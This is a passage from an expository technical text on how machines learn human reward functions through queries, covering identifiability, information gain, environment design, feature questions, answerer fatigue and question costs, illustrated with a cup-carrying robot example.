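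The second condition sometimes removes the ambiguity. In one of their examples, two hidden states look the same, but the sequences they belong to differ in length. After a short gap, the person thinks one state is more likely, and after a longer gap, they think both are equally likely. The two gaps give two different averages of the same two unknown rewards, which is enough to work out both rewards.

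Lang and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated person and an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the answers cannot reveal how the person values a success with the messages suppressed. In four cases, ordinary reward learning led to a bad policy. A learner with the correct model of what the person could see found the best policy in three of them, though one of those successes was luck because ambiguity remained. It failed in the fourth because of remaining ambiguity.

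A correct model of the person can make the outcome worse. Suppose two actions look the same to the person and have the same reward, and a third action, which the person can tell apart from them, is better. A learner that wrongly assumes the person sees everything will rank the actions correctly. A learner with the correct model knows only the average reward of the two actions that look the same, so it may assign one a very high reward and the other a very low one, and choose the first. The correct model helps only if the learner also accounts for the reward functions it cannot rule out.

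## Other questions that can tell the hypotheses apart

Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the available queries, so a machine whose queries all have zero information gain may need a different kind of query. Suppose the cup robot has nearly ruled out A, and a designer adds a pair of videos showing the robot passing a cat, one by the near route and one by the wide route. With the usual 10% error rate, that pair has an information gain of 0.531 bits.

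The robot can compute this gain before anyone films the videos, because the formula uses only the current beliefs and the answers that each hypothesis predicts. A designer can therefore score questions that the robot cannot yet ask, and add those for which the remaining hypotheses predict different answers.

### Ambiguity that a new environment can remove

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much of the ambiguity new environments can remove. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's reward function by watching them act. An environment here consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and the discount factor, but not the rewards. The person acts optimally, and the machine sees what they would do in every state.

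Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. They prove that this is the case exactly when one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other:

$$R' = \alpha R + c, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Ambiguity between equivalent reward functions is called representational. No environment can remove it, but it is harmless because equivalent reward functions always make the same actions optimal. All other ambiguity is experimental, meaning that some environment not yet tried would separate the reward functions. The cup robot's uncertainty about B and C is experimental because a home with a cat would resolve it.

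No behaviour can rule out a constant reward function, because someone who is indifferent to everything might act in any way. Amin and Singh therefore require a learner to find the true reward function only if it is not constant.

Their example of experimental ambiguity is a maze in which a person always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. This could be because only $x$ is rewarding, or because another square $y$ is also rewarding, but less so, and the person passes through it when it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right and how much $y$ is worth. Suppose the person settles at $y$, four steps away, when $x$ is eleven steps away. If the discount factor is 0.8 and we ignore rewards along the way, the reward at $y$ must be at least $0.8^7$, or about 21%, of the reward at $x$.

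### Choosing the environments

A learner that can build any environment does not need many. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards. To do this, it pairs the states and lets the person choose, in each state, between staying and moving to its partner. Each environment halves the number of candidates, as in a knockout tournament.

In every other state $s$, the person then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha_s$ and to the best state otherwise. This is the standard gamble from medical decision-making, except that the person acts instead of answering. On a scale from 0 (worst state) to 1 (best state), the reward of $s$ is $1 - \alpha_s$ at the value of $\alpha_s$ where the person would switch. The learner finds this value for all states at once by repeatedly halving the range of each $\alpha_s$.

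With $d$ states and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the procedure needs a number of environments proportional to $\log(d/\epsilon)$. Twenty-one environments are enough for 100 states and an error of 0.01: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

Real experimenters can't set an action's transition probabilities however they like, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that chooses from a fixed list of environments. For each environment, their greedy rule takes the least informative behaviour consistent with any of the remaining reward functions and calculates the volume of reward functions that this behaviour would exclude. It then picks the environment where that volume is largest.

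Let $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ be the largest volume that any strategy is guaranteed to exclude with $n$ environments, and let $V$ be the initial volume. The greedy rule excludes at least $\mathrm{OPT}_n - \epsilon$ with $n \ln(V/\epsilon)$ environments. If $V = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it needs at most 4.6 times as many environments as the best strategy. Unlike the 1978 theorem about sets chosen in advance, this proof covers adaptive choices. The person never errs, so an excluded reward function stays excluded, and two answers cannot cancel out as they can for the cup robot. But the guarantee only compares the greedy rule with strategies that use the same list of environments. If no home on that list has a cat, even the best strategy cannot separate B from C.

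Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best result from a single maze had an error of more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy rule, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The greedy rule reached the random method's 0.97 after 16 mazes, although it considered only ten candidate mazes each time.

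Excluding a large volume of reward functions does not necessarily improve any decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the environment $T$ where the machine's uncertainty would cost the most:

$$\max_T \Bigl( \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{R,T}\bigr] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^{\pi}_{R,T}\bigr] \Bigr)$$

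Here $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $T$ under reward function $R$. The expression in brackets is the value of perfect information, calculated separately for each environment. For B and C, this value is 1 in the home with a cat and 0 in the home without one, so the cup robot would ask for a demonstration near the cat. If the value is positive, no single policy is best under every hypothesis, so a person who acts optimally must behave differently under some of them. If the value is zero in every environment on the list, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in those environments.

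Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze that has three goals. In a fixed maze, the person always walks to the nearest goal and never reveals the other two. Three mazes chosen in turn reveal all three goals. They point out that creating a new environment may only require moving an object or adding an obstacle.

### Learning from a series of tasks

Often the machine has to work while it learns. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a machine that performs a series of tasks for the same person. The reward in task $t$ is $\theta_\star + R_t$. The machine knows $R_t$, which might reward a car for parking successfully. It does not know $\theta_\star$, which represents the person's lasting concerns, such as not boxing in the neighbours' cars.

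Behavioural equivalence is stricter in this setting, because two versions of $\theta_\star$ are equivalent only if they differ by a constant. Adding a constant to $\theta_\star$ still changes nothing, but doubling $\theta_\star$ does, because courtesy would then count for more relative to parking.

If the machine can choose the tasks, it can use one simple environment for all of them. In each state the person either stays or moves to a reference state whose reward is fixed at 0. The person stays if $\theta_\star(s) + R_t(s)$ is positive, so the machine can vary $R_t(s)$ to halve the range of possible values of $\theta_\star(s)$ with each demonstration. It can do this for all states simultaneously, so the number of demonstrations needed for an error of $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ and doesn't depend on the number of states. For rewards between −1 and 1 and an error of 0.01,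 seven demonstrations are enough.

Usually the machine has to take the tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues then let it propose a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than $\epsilon$, that counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they wanted. The machine keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains all remaining candidates for $\theta_\star$, and acts as if the centre were true. Each mistake rules out at least the half of the ellipsoid on one side of the centre. The machine then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left, whose volume is smaller by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$. A small region around the true $\theta_\star$ always survives, so the shrinking has to stop, and the number of mistakes is at most

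$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of unknown rewards. For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this allows about 1,065 mistakes. The bound holds for any sequence of tasks, however unhelpful. Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ in the worst case.

The bound does not guarantee that the machine will learn $\theta_\star$. If the same task keeps recurring, the machine can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, but it also learns nothing more. A cup robot that works for years in homes without cats will still not have learned whether B or C is true. It may propose the near route in its first home with a cat, and the person has to notice the mistake before the robot acts on it.

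Choosing the task reward does not help if the environment is fixed and unsuitable. In a home without a cat, no policy passes near one, so the person's behaviour reveals nothing about B and C, whatever reward the robot adds.

### Asking which feature mattered

Changing the question can also help when the environment stays the same. Suppose that in every pair of videos, the slow carry also stays further from the cat. Someone who prefers it may care about speed or about the cat, and comparisons alone cannot show which. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a second question after each comparison, which asks what feature was most responsible for the choice. They assume that the person names feature $f$ with probability

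$$P(f \mid \omega, Q) = \frac{e^{\beta\,|\omega_f|\,|\Delta\Phi_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,|\omega_i|\,|\Delta\Phi_i|}}$$

where $\omega_f$ is the weight of the feature and $\Delta\Phi_f$ is the difference between the two options on that feature. (The paper first prints the formula without the bars around the weight, which would make a strongly disliked feature an unlikely answer. A later formula includes them.)

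Suppose the options in the example differ by 1 on both features, and $\beta = 1$. One hypothesis gives speed a weight of 2 and the cat none, and the other does the reverse. Both predict that the person picks the slow carry 88% of the time, so the comparison has zero gain. The feature question has a gain of 0.47 bits, because each hypothesis predicts an 88% chance that the person will name the feature it weights.

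But if the videos show no cat, the two options do not differ in distance from a cat. Hypotheses B and C then also predict the same answer to the feature question, so this kind of question can separate only features that vary in the videos.

Basu and colleagues tested the method with ten students, who answered 20 questions of each kind about how a simulated car should drive. In ten new traffic scenes, the students chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. In simulation, letting users answer "I don't know" to the feature question improved learning, but adding that option to the robot's response model made learning much worse. They suspect the problem lies in volume removal, the criterion they used to choose questions.

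*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) goes further and asks which option is better on each feature separately. This requires the reward to be a sum of one term per feature. Both methods also need features that the designer can explain to the person.

### Combining sources

Combining different kinds of data can separate more hypotheses than using one kind alone. Skalse and colleagues call two data sources incomparable if each can separate some reward functions that the other cannot. They prove in Theorem 4.1 that two incomparable sources together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone, because the combined data fail to separate two reward functions only if both sources fail to separate them.

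For the cup robot, videos without a cat give the classes {A} and {B, C}. Suppose the robot could also ask whether it may pass near the cat, and someone who wants speed would say yes because that route is shorter. This question alone gives the classes {A, B} and {C}, so the videos and the question together separate all three hypotheses.

Skalse and colleagues warn that most data sources appear to have similar kinds of ambiguity in a fixed environment. For example, their results show that if unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories can't tell two hypotheses apart, demonstrations in the same environment can't either, at least under the usual models of people who sometimes err. Demonstrations may still speed up learning.

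Other kinds of questions can help more when the comparisons are error-free. In the earlier spill example, such comparisons could not show whether carrying the cup slowly is better than carrying it fast and spilling it half the time. A demonstration by someone who acts optimally and faces that choice would settle it. More often, though, the way to reduce ambiguity is to collect data from several environments, as Skalse and colleagues also suggest.

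### Comparing types of question on one scale

A robot that can ask several types of question has to decide between them. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, treat every answer as a choice that accepts some trajectories and rejects others. The probability of an answer $c$ is

$$P(c \mid \omega) = \frac{\sum_{\xi \in c^+} e^{\beta\,\omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi \in c^+ \cup\, c^-} e^{\beta\,\omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)}}$$

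where $c^+$ contains the accepted trajectories and $c^-$ the rejected ones. With two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. A demonstration accepts one trajectory and rejects all the others that start from the same state.

| Type of question | What the robot presents | What the person can answer | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A starting state | Any trajectory from that state | 20 |
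| Correction | One trajectory | A better trajectory | 15 |
| Preference | Two trajectories | One of the two | 10 |
| Binary reward | One trajectory | Good or bad | 5 |

Because all four types now have answer probabilities under every hypothesis, the program can compute each question's information gain in bits and ask the one with the highest gain. In the simulated control and pizza-arranging tasks, it usually requested one demonstration and then switched to preferences. When it had to ask every question from the same starting state, further demonstrations would have been nearly identical to the first. Averaged over the tasks, it learned better than programs that used a single type of question or a fixed order of types.

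The program accounts for cost by dividing the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, which is questionable. A demonstration costs four times as much as a binary question but needs to provide only 1.9 times the information to be chosen. If the designer expressed the same costs in units a tenth of the size, 1.35 times would be enough.

Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated teacher never makes mistakes and that the robot cannot choose the state from which it asks. The second limitation matters more for the cup robot, because in a room without a cat, all four types of question have a gain of zero for B and C, so the program would have no useful question to choose.

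### Features that the person neglected to teach

The videos give no information about the cat because of what the designer filmed. Demonstrations can have the same gap because of what the person paid attention to. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup. The person always keeps the cup upright but carries it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In the paper's model, the demonstrations depend only on the product of a feature's weight and the attention it received, so they cannot show which of the two was near zero.

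The robot can still detect which features a person neglected, because these vary much more between demonstrations than the features the person controlled. It compares the observed variation with simulations in which each feature did or did not matter, then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, these new demonstrations slightly improved the learned behaviour, while demonstrations without such guidance made it slightly worse.

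A person who struggled to demonstrate something may struggle again, so the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), uses comparison queries instead of new demonstrations. It also changes the robot's starting prior. After learning from the first demonstrations, the robot has beliefs about every feature, including confident but false beliefs about the neglected ones. An ordinary learner would use its early queries to correct these false beliefs.

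The new method summarises the beliefs about the weights as a Gaussian distribution and edits it in three ways:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the mean and the spread.
- For neglected features, it discards what the demonstrations suggested and makes the prior flat, so that all values within the allowed range are equally likely.
- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the prior near zero. A language model decides which features these are, and the more consistent its verdicts, the tighter the prior.

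Most of the uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so choosing queries by information gain automatically favours pairs that differ on them.

The robot can also explain each query by telling the person which feature it is uncertain about and asking them to focus on that feature. The response model then assumes that the person ignores all other features. This makes some queries more useful, but if the two options agree on the named feature, the model gives each answer a 50% chance under every hypothesis, so the query has zero information gain.

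### What the new prior and the explanations achieved

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil past a stove or a coffee cup past a laptop, in 20 set-ups where the demonstrations neglected one or two features. They measured the true reward of the 20 trajectories that the robot rated highest. On average, this reward was 13.0% higher with the new prior than with standard active learning after five queries, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four queries in one of the stove set-ups. A version that changed the prior only for irrelevant features gained less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding false beliefs about the neglected features.

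The method depends on a correct diagnosis. When the program misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and had to use queries to recover it.

Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. They made little difference when there were two neglected features, but when there was only one, performance peaked after a few queries and then declined. When the researchers added correct explanations to standard active learning, performance levelled off below that of the version without them in every setting. The method limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so as the weight of the named feature grows, the others have to shrink. If the cat's weight rises to 0.9, for example, the weight for keeping the cup upright can be at most 0.44. The person's answers cannot correct this, because the person is supposed to ignore the cup when answering.

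In the study with people, 12 participants answered ten queries for each of two tasks, with the old or new prior and with or without explanations, in all four combinations. The new prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, while the choice of prior had no effect on workload. However, participants did not significantly prefer any of the four versions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

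Explanations helped people even with the old prior, unlike in the simulation, probably because the simulated users weighed every feature correctly without help, which people do not. The robot always received the true list of neglected features, so the study shows that the method can work when the diagnosis is right. The study did not test how well the method finds personal wishes, because the researchers told participants what the robot should achieve and measured success against that goal.

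Merker and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. The demonstrations neglected the distance to the cat. After ten simulated answers, the arm still carried the knife much closer to the cat with standard active learning than with the new method.

### Situations that nobody can safely stage

Some of the most informative behaviours are too dangerous to perform. Merker and colleagues showed all comparison queries in simulation, because a real robot arm executing arbitrary trajectories could hurt someone. A safety filter would prevent that, but the person answering the queries would then see only acceptable behaviour. A reward model trained on such examples tends to overrate behaviour that people would reject.

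In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) have the machine invent the situations it asks about. They illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from a track with several people to a track with fewer. Under one hypothesis, the person wants to minimise deaths, and under the other, they would never divert a train towards anyone. If one track is empty, or the train is already heading for the smaller group, both hypotheses imply the same action. They differ only in the rare case where diverting the train would kill fewer people, but still some.

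The program first learns from recorded behaviour what situations look like and how actions change them. It then searches for imaginary trajectories that maximise

$$J(\xi) + \lambda \log p(\xi)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be and $p$ is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model. With $\lambda = 0$, the program may invent scenes that a person cannot make sense of. With a large $\lambda$, it produces only ordinary ones. The program uses four versions of $J$, which favour trajectories on which an ensemble disagrees, trajectories with a very high predicted reward, those with a very low one, and those unlike any seen before. Asking about a very high predicted reward can expose behaviour that the model likes and the person does not.

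In a simulated navigation task, the program learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. The users were also simulated, so their answers about imaginary cases were guaranteed to be correct.

The program can only invent situations by recombining what its recordings contain. If it had learned from rooms without cats, it would be unlikely to generate a situation with a cat, and a designer would still have to add one.

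People's answers about imagined cases may also differ from what they really want. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but in fact want a more defensive one. Asking more questions of the same kind does not correct this error. The cup robot's calculations assume that each answer has a separate 10% chance of being wrong, so that mistakes average out. If someone is relaxed about the cat in a video but would be alarmed by a hot cup passing over a real cat, they will give the same misleading answer every time, and the robot will become more confident in B with each answer.

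## What a question costs the person who answers

The value of information does not include the burden on the person who answers, most obviously the time it takes. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people with paralysis watched recorded videos of an assistive robot and compared its behaviours in pairs. There were 153 possible pairs. The researchers ended each session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, and by then participants had compared about 41. At that pace of 44 seconds per comparison, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

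The mental effort of answering a question is separate from the time it takes, because a quick choice between two nearly equal options can be harder than a slow choice where one option is clearly better.

Questions can also annoy or mislead people. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that already knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question may compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. The person then concludes that the robot still hasn't learned to stack dishes. Habibian and colleagues therefore choose questions that are informative and also show what the robot has learned. In their tests, the robot learned as fast as it did with questions chosen only for being informative.

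Some answers reveal private information, such as a person's health or budget. A long series of questions can also make the later answers worse.

### Adding the costs to the calculation

| Cost | How it enters the model |
|---|---|
| Time, if all questions take about as long | A fixed price $c$ for every question |
| Mental effort or disclosure | A price $c(Q)$ that depends on the question |
| Annoyance | A price $c_n$ that rises with the number $n$ already asked |
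| Refusals and people who give up | A probability of getting a reply |
| Fatigue | A response model with more errors in later answers |

The machine can subtract a fixed amount from the value of every question to account for the burden on the person who answers. If that amount is 0.2 units of reward, the 90% accurate question about the cat has a net value of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in the home with a cat.

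Bıyık and colleagues give an example of a price that depends on the question. Let $\Psi_i$ be the difference between two trajectories on feature $i$, and let $i^*$ be the feature with the largest difference. The price is

$$c(Q) = \epsilon - |\Psi_{i^*}| + \max_{j \neq i^*} |\Psi_j|$$

where $\epsilon$ is a constant. If two carries differ by 2 in speed and by 0.5 in distance from the cat, the price is $\epsilon - 1.5$. If they differ by 2 and 1.8, it is $\epsilon - 0.2$. The first pair is cheaper because the person can concentrate on speed, while the second requires weighing speed against the cat. Bıyık and colleagues tested this price only in simulation, so it remains an assumption that people find such pairs easier to interpret.

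If the cost per question rises as more are asked, an early question also raises the cost of every later one. Suppose the first question costs 0.02 and each further one costs 0.02 more than the last. Ten questions then cost 1.10. An extra question at the start would add 0.22, with 0.02 for the question itself and 0.20 because each of the ten that follow costs 0.02 more. The cost can also rise in steps. In the simulation of *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), for example, an annotator's fatigue rises when the number of completed labels passes certain thresholds.

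A designer can combine these terms but should avoid counting the same harm twice. If the response model already includes the errors people make when they are tired, the penalty for asking a question should count only how unpleasant it is to be tired.

### Questions that get no reply

*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) studies questionnaires about which of several products people would choose. A program estimates the share of people who prefer each product, and it can ask about all the products at once or only some of them. A longer list can yield more information, but more people may skip the question.

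Their method multiplies the information gain of each question by the estimated probability of a reply. It estimates this probability separately for each number of options, as

$$\frac{a + N_1}{a + b + N_1 + N_0}$$

where $N_1$ people have replied to questions of that length, $N_0$ have not, and $a$ and $b$ express the initial guess. With $a = b = 1$, suppose 3 of 10 people have replied to questions with seven options and 9 of 10 to questions with two. The estimates are 0.33 and 0.83. If the long question has a gain of 0.9 bits and the short one 0.5, the weighted gains are 0.30 and 0.42, so the program asks the short one.

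Fukuda and Inoue simulated asking 100 questions about seven products, choosing each question from 120 candidates. The final squared error was 0.0130 for random questions, 0.0152 for ordinary information gain and 0.0119 for the weighted version. Ordinary information gain did worse than random choice, probably because it favoured long questions that often went unanswered. The size of this effect depends on how willing the simulated people were to reply, and real respondents might be more or less willing.

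The weighting doesn't account for the annoyance of a question that the person reads and then skips. It also leaves the beliefs unchanged when nobody replies, which assumes that silence carries no information. That could be wrong for the cup robot. If people who don't mind the robot passing near their cat are more likely to ignore a question about it, silence is evidence for B. The response model could then include "no reply" as another possible answer, much like "About Equal".

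### What fatigue does to an answer

When two equally likely hypotheses predict opposite answers to a question, an answer that is right 90% of the time carries 0.531 bits, as in the earlier examples. If fatigue lowers the person's accuracy to 70%, the entropy of their errors rises from 0.469 to 0.881 bits, and the answer carries only 0.119 bits. The robot would then need at least five answers to get as much information as it got from one answer at 90% accuracy.

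An answer's value for a decision can fall even faster. In the home with a cat, it drops from 0.5 to zero, because a "yes" from a tired person is too weak as evidence to make the robot switch to the near route.

A robot that ignores fatigue can do worse than one that asks nothing. Suppose it still assumes the person answers correctly 90% of the time, when fatigue has lowered that to 70%. It takes the near route after a "yes", which is then worth 7 on average, and the wide route after a "no", which is worth 8. It predicts an average of 8.5 but gets 7.5, less than the 8 it would get without asking. The rule that information never has negative value holds only if the response model is right.

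*APRICOT* (2024) reports a related result for a robot that learns how a person wants things done at home. For more complicated preferences, asking too many questions made what the robot learned less accurate. The drop came from mistakes by the language models that answered in place of people, and these mistakes had the same effect as fatigue.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, fatigue corresponds to a lower $\beta$. The reward difference that gives 90% correct answers at $\beta = 1$ gives only 70% at $\beta = 0.39$. Survey researchers have measured whether people's answers change this much.

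### People who answer a series of choices

Transport researchers often ask people to choose repeatedly between trips that differ in time and price. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) estimated a separate scale for each choice in the series. The scale multiplies the rewards, as $\beta$ does, so a falling scale indicates fatigue and a rising one indicates learning. The standard evidence for fatigue was a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which the scale fell significantly over a series of up to 16 choices. Some later studies found no change, and others found that answers became more consistent over the first six or nine choices and then noisier.

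Hess and colleagues analysed five surveys of 8 to 16 choices per person. Each person got the choices in a random order, which matters because a hard choice that always came last would look like fatigue. None of the surveys showed a clear downward trend in scale, which is higher when answers are less random. In one sample of drivers in Atlanta, scale rose, especially after the fourth choice. In a Danish survey, non-commuters picked the left-hand option so often in their first choice that travel time had no significant effect on it, but this habit weakened quickly in later choices.

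The first answers can therefore be the least useful. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, suggests starting with practice questions for this reason. It also cites some evidence that errors and dropouts increase as the number of choices approaches or exceeds 20. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, the accuracy of a model of participants' choices fell only slightly, from 70.1% for early choices to 69.6% for middle ones and 69.1% for late ones.

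### Long interviews

The evidence for fatigue is much stronger when sessions last for hours. Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, randomised the order of sections in two- to three-hour interviews with about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi. When people had to list items themselves, such as gifts of money, each additional hour before the question reduced the number they gave by 26% to 64%. When the interviewer read out a fixed list, people were 10% to 19% more likely to report nothing for an item. Reported spending on food fell by 25% per hour.

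*I Am So Tired! I Don't Know What to Do!*, a randomised experiment listed by the Bank of Canada, found that measured financial literacy was 5% to 15% lower when the literacy questions came at the end of a survey. But *Survey ordering and the measurement of welfare* (2025) delayed questions about household assets by about an hour and found no effect in the full sample.

Most of these questions ask for facts, so the percentages don't transfer to a robot's comparisons. But Jeong and colleagues discuss a possible explanation that does apply, which is that people learn to say "no" because a "yes" leads to follow-up questions. If the cup robot followed every "yes" about the cat with three more questions, tired people might start saying "no". Their errors would then all favour C, so more answers would not average them out.

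### Labels for language models and answers to robots

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses from an assistant and judged some of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If their wishes had not changed and each answer was independently right with probability $p$, the two answers would agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 68% when $p$ is 0.8. An answer that is right with probability 0.8 carries 0.278 bits about two equally likely hypotheses.

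Agreement was 73.9% when the person had at first found one response much better and 58.6% when they had found it only slightly better. By the same calculation, answers about slight preferences are right about 71% of the time. This makes them almost as noisy as the tired person's answers in the example above, even without a long session. A designer may therefore gain more from choosing pairs with a clear winner under each hypothesis than from asking fewer questions.

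Studies that track the same annotators over time give mixed results. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in seven batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the late batches. This could mean they had begun to label without thinking. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), by contrast, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times to 61 items and the other to 67, and how often they used the main label changed little within a batch.

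The answer format also affects how much effort answering takes. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared three formats for judging pairs of responses, with five annotators per format. Annotators took 15.7% less time with a format that can record hesitation than with a forced choice, and the quality of their work declined less over long sessions.

People may be willing to answer only a few questions, even if they could answer more. In *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 crowd workers searched for products by answering a program's questions in 552 conversations. They answered nine questions per product on average but said they would be willing to answer six. They were right 77% of the time, wrong 12% and unsure 11%. Choosing good questions doesn't always save effort. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites an earlier comparison in which a robot's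 questions improved what it learned but did not significantly reduce the time people spent teaching it.

No single fatigue curve fits all of this evidence. A dozen short choices seem to do little harm to most people's answers, whereas hours of interviewing or half an hour of robot videos can be too much for some. A designer could measure fatigue by repeating an early question late in the session. The error rate alone would be misleading, because a machine that chooses its own questions doesn't ask them in random order. If later pairs are closer in reward, people will make more mistakes on them even when they aren't tired.

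### An agent that pays for its questions

In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that performs a series of online tasks for the same user, such as booking flights and restaurants. The agent values an answer by its expected benefit over all future tasks, minus a penalty for asking. In their example, knowing which seat the user prefers improves each flight booking by 0.05, and the penalty is 0.15. The question isn't worth asking for a single booking, but it is for four, because their combined gain is 0.20.

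Every question has an asking cost, which is fixed for its topic and applies even if the user refuses to answer. An answer that discloses something sensitive adds a disclosure cost. The net utility is the total utility of the tasks minus 0.5 times the asking cost and 0.25 times the disclosure cost.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent with 180 simulated users over ten tasks each:

| Method | Questions per user | Utility of the tasks | Net utility |
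|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Count only the current task | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| Count future tasks and costs | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Count future tasks, ignore asking cost | 6.7 | 7.179 | 6.498 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |

Removing the asking cost from the agent's calculation raised the number of questions to 1.79 times the original. The extra answers improved task results by 0.070 in total, but net utility fell by 0.257. Removing the disclosure cost instead hardly affected task results, but the agent collected more sensitive information, which raised the average disclosure cost from 0.058 to 0.092.

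Letting a language model pick the facts that seemed most worth knowing was worse than asking nothing. The model asked 11.3 questions per user and collected every available fact that had no effect on any task. Over ten tasks, the advantage of counting future tasks rather than only the current one was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

These results depend on the penalties that the researchers chose for asking. If the agents had asked the same questions but both penalties had been about a fifth as high, ignoring them when choosing questions would have worked as well as considering them. Asking everything would have matched the full method only if the penalties had been about 8% of their assumed values. The case against asking everything is therefore fairly robust, but the case against a few extra questions depends on how much they bother people, which can't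 be measured with simulated users.

### Converting minutes into bits

Wang and colleagues have the advantage of measuring the benefit of a question and the burden of answering it in the same units. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for that burden from the question's information gain, so someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

In their experiment, the constant $\epsilon$ played this role. They simulated 100 users and waited until the accuracy of the learned weights had stayed within a range of 0.02 for three questions in a row. For each user, they found the $\epsilon$ that would make the gain minus the price zero at that point, then used the average $\epsilon$ for 100 new users. This value makes the robot stop around when learning levels off, but it doesn't measure how burdensome anyone found the questions.

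No fixed conversion between bits and reward would work in every case, because the value of a bit depends on the situation. The 90% accurate question about the cat gains the robot 0.531 bits in a home with a cat and in one without, but if answering lowers the person's reward by 0.2 units, the question is worth asking only in the home with a cat. If the designer sets a minimum gain for asking, the robot asks in both homes when the minimum is below 0.531 bits and in neither when it is higher.

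The value of information is already in units of reward, so it needs no such conversion. Someone still has to set the cost of a question, but the person who answers can help. For someone who doesn't mind the robot passing near the cat, the near route is worth 2 more than the wide one. If they would answer up to ten questions to get the near route for one cup, each question costs them about 0.2. Someone who finds every video exhausting might answer only two, which would make the cost 1 per question.

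## Rules for when to stop asking

Once the machine has a measure of the burden of asking a question, it can stop when no answer would be worth that burden. Many systems use simpler rules, and the differences between rules matter most when the remaining hypotheses predict the same answers. Suppose the person has answered "slow" for each of the cup robot's first three pairs of videos. Hypothesis A (fast) now has a probability of about 0.001. B (passing near the cat is fine) and C (keep away from the cat) have nearly 0.5 each, and the robot still has only videos without a cat to show.

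### Four rules after three "slow" answers

A fixed budget is the simplest rule. With a budget of ten questions, the robot would show seven more pairs of videos, even though the next pair has an information gain of only 0.003 bits. But with a budget, the questions always end, and the person can know beforehand how many there will be.

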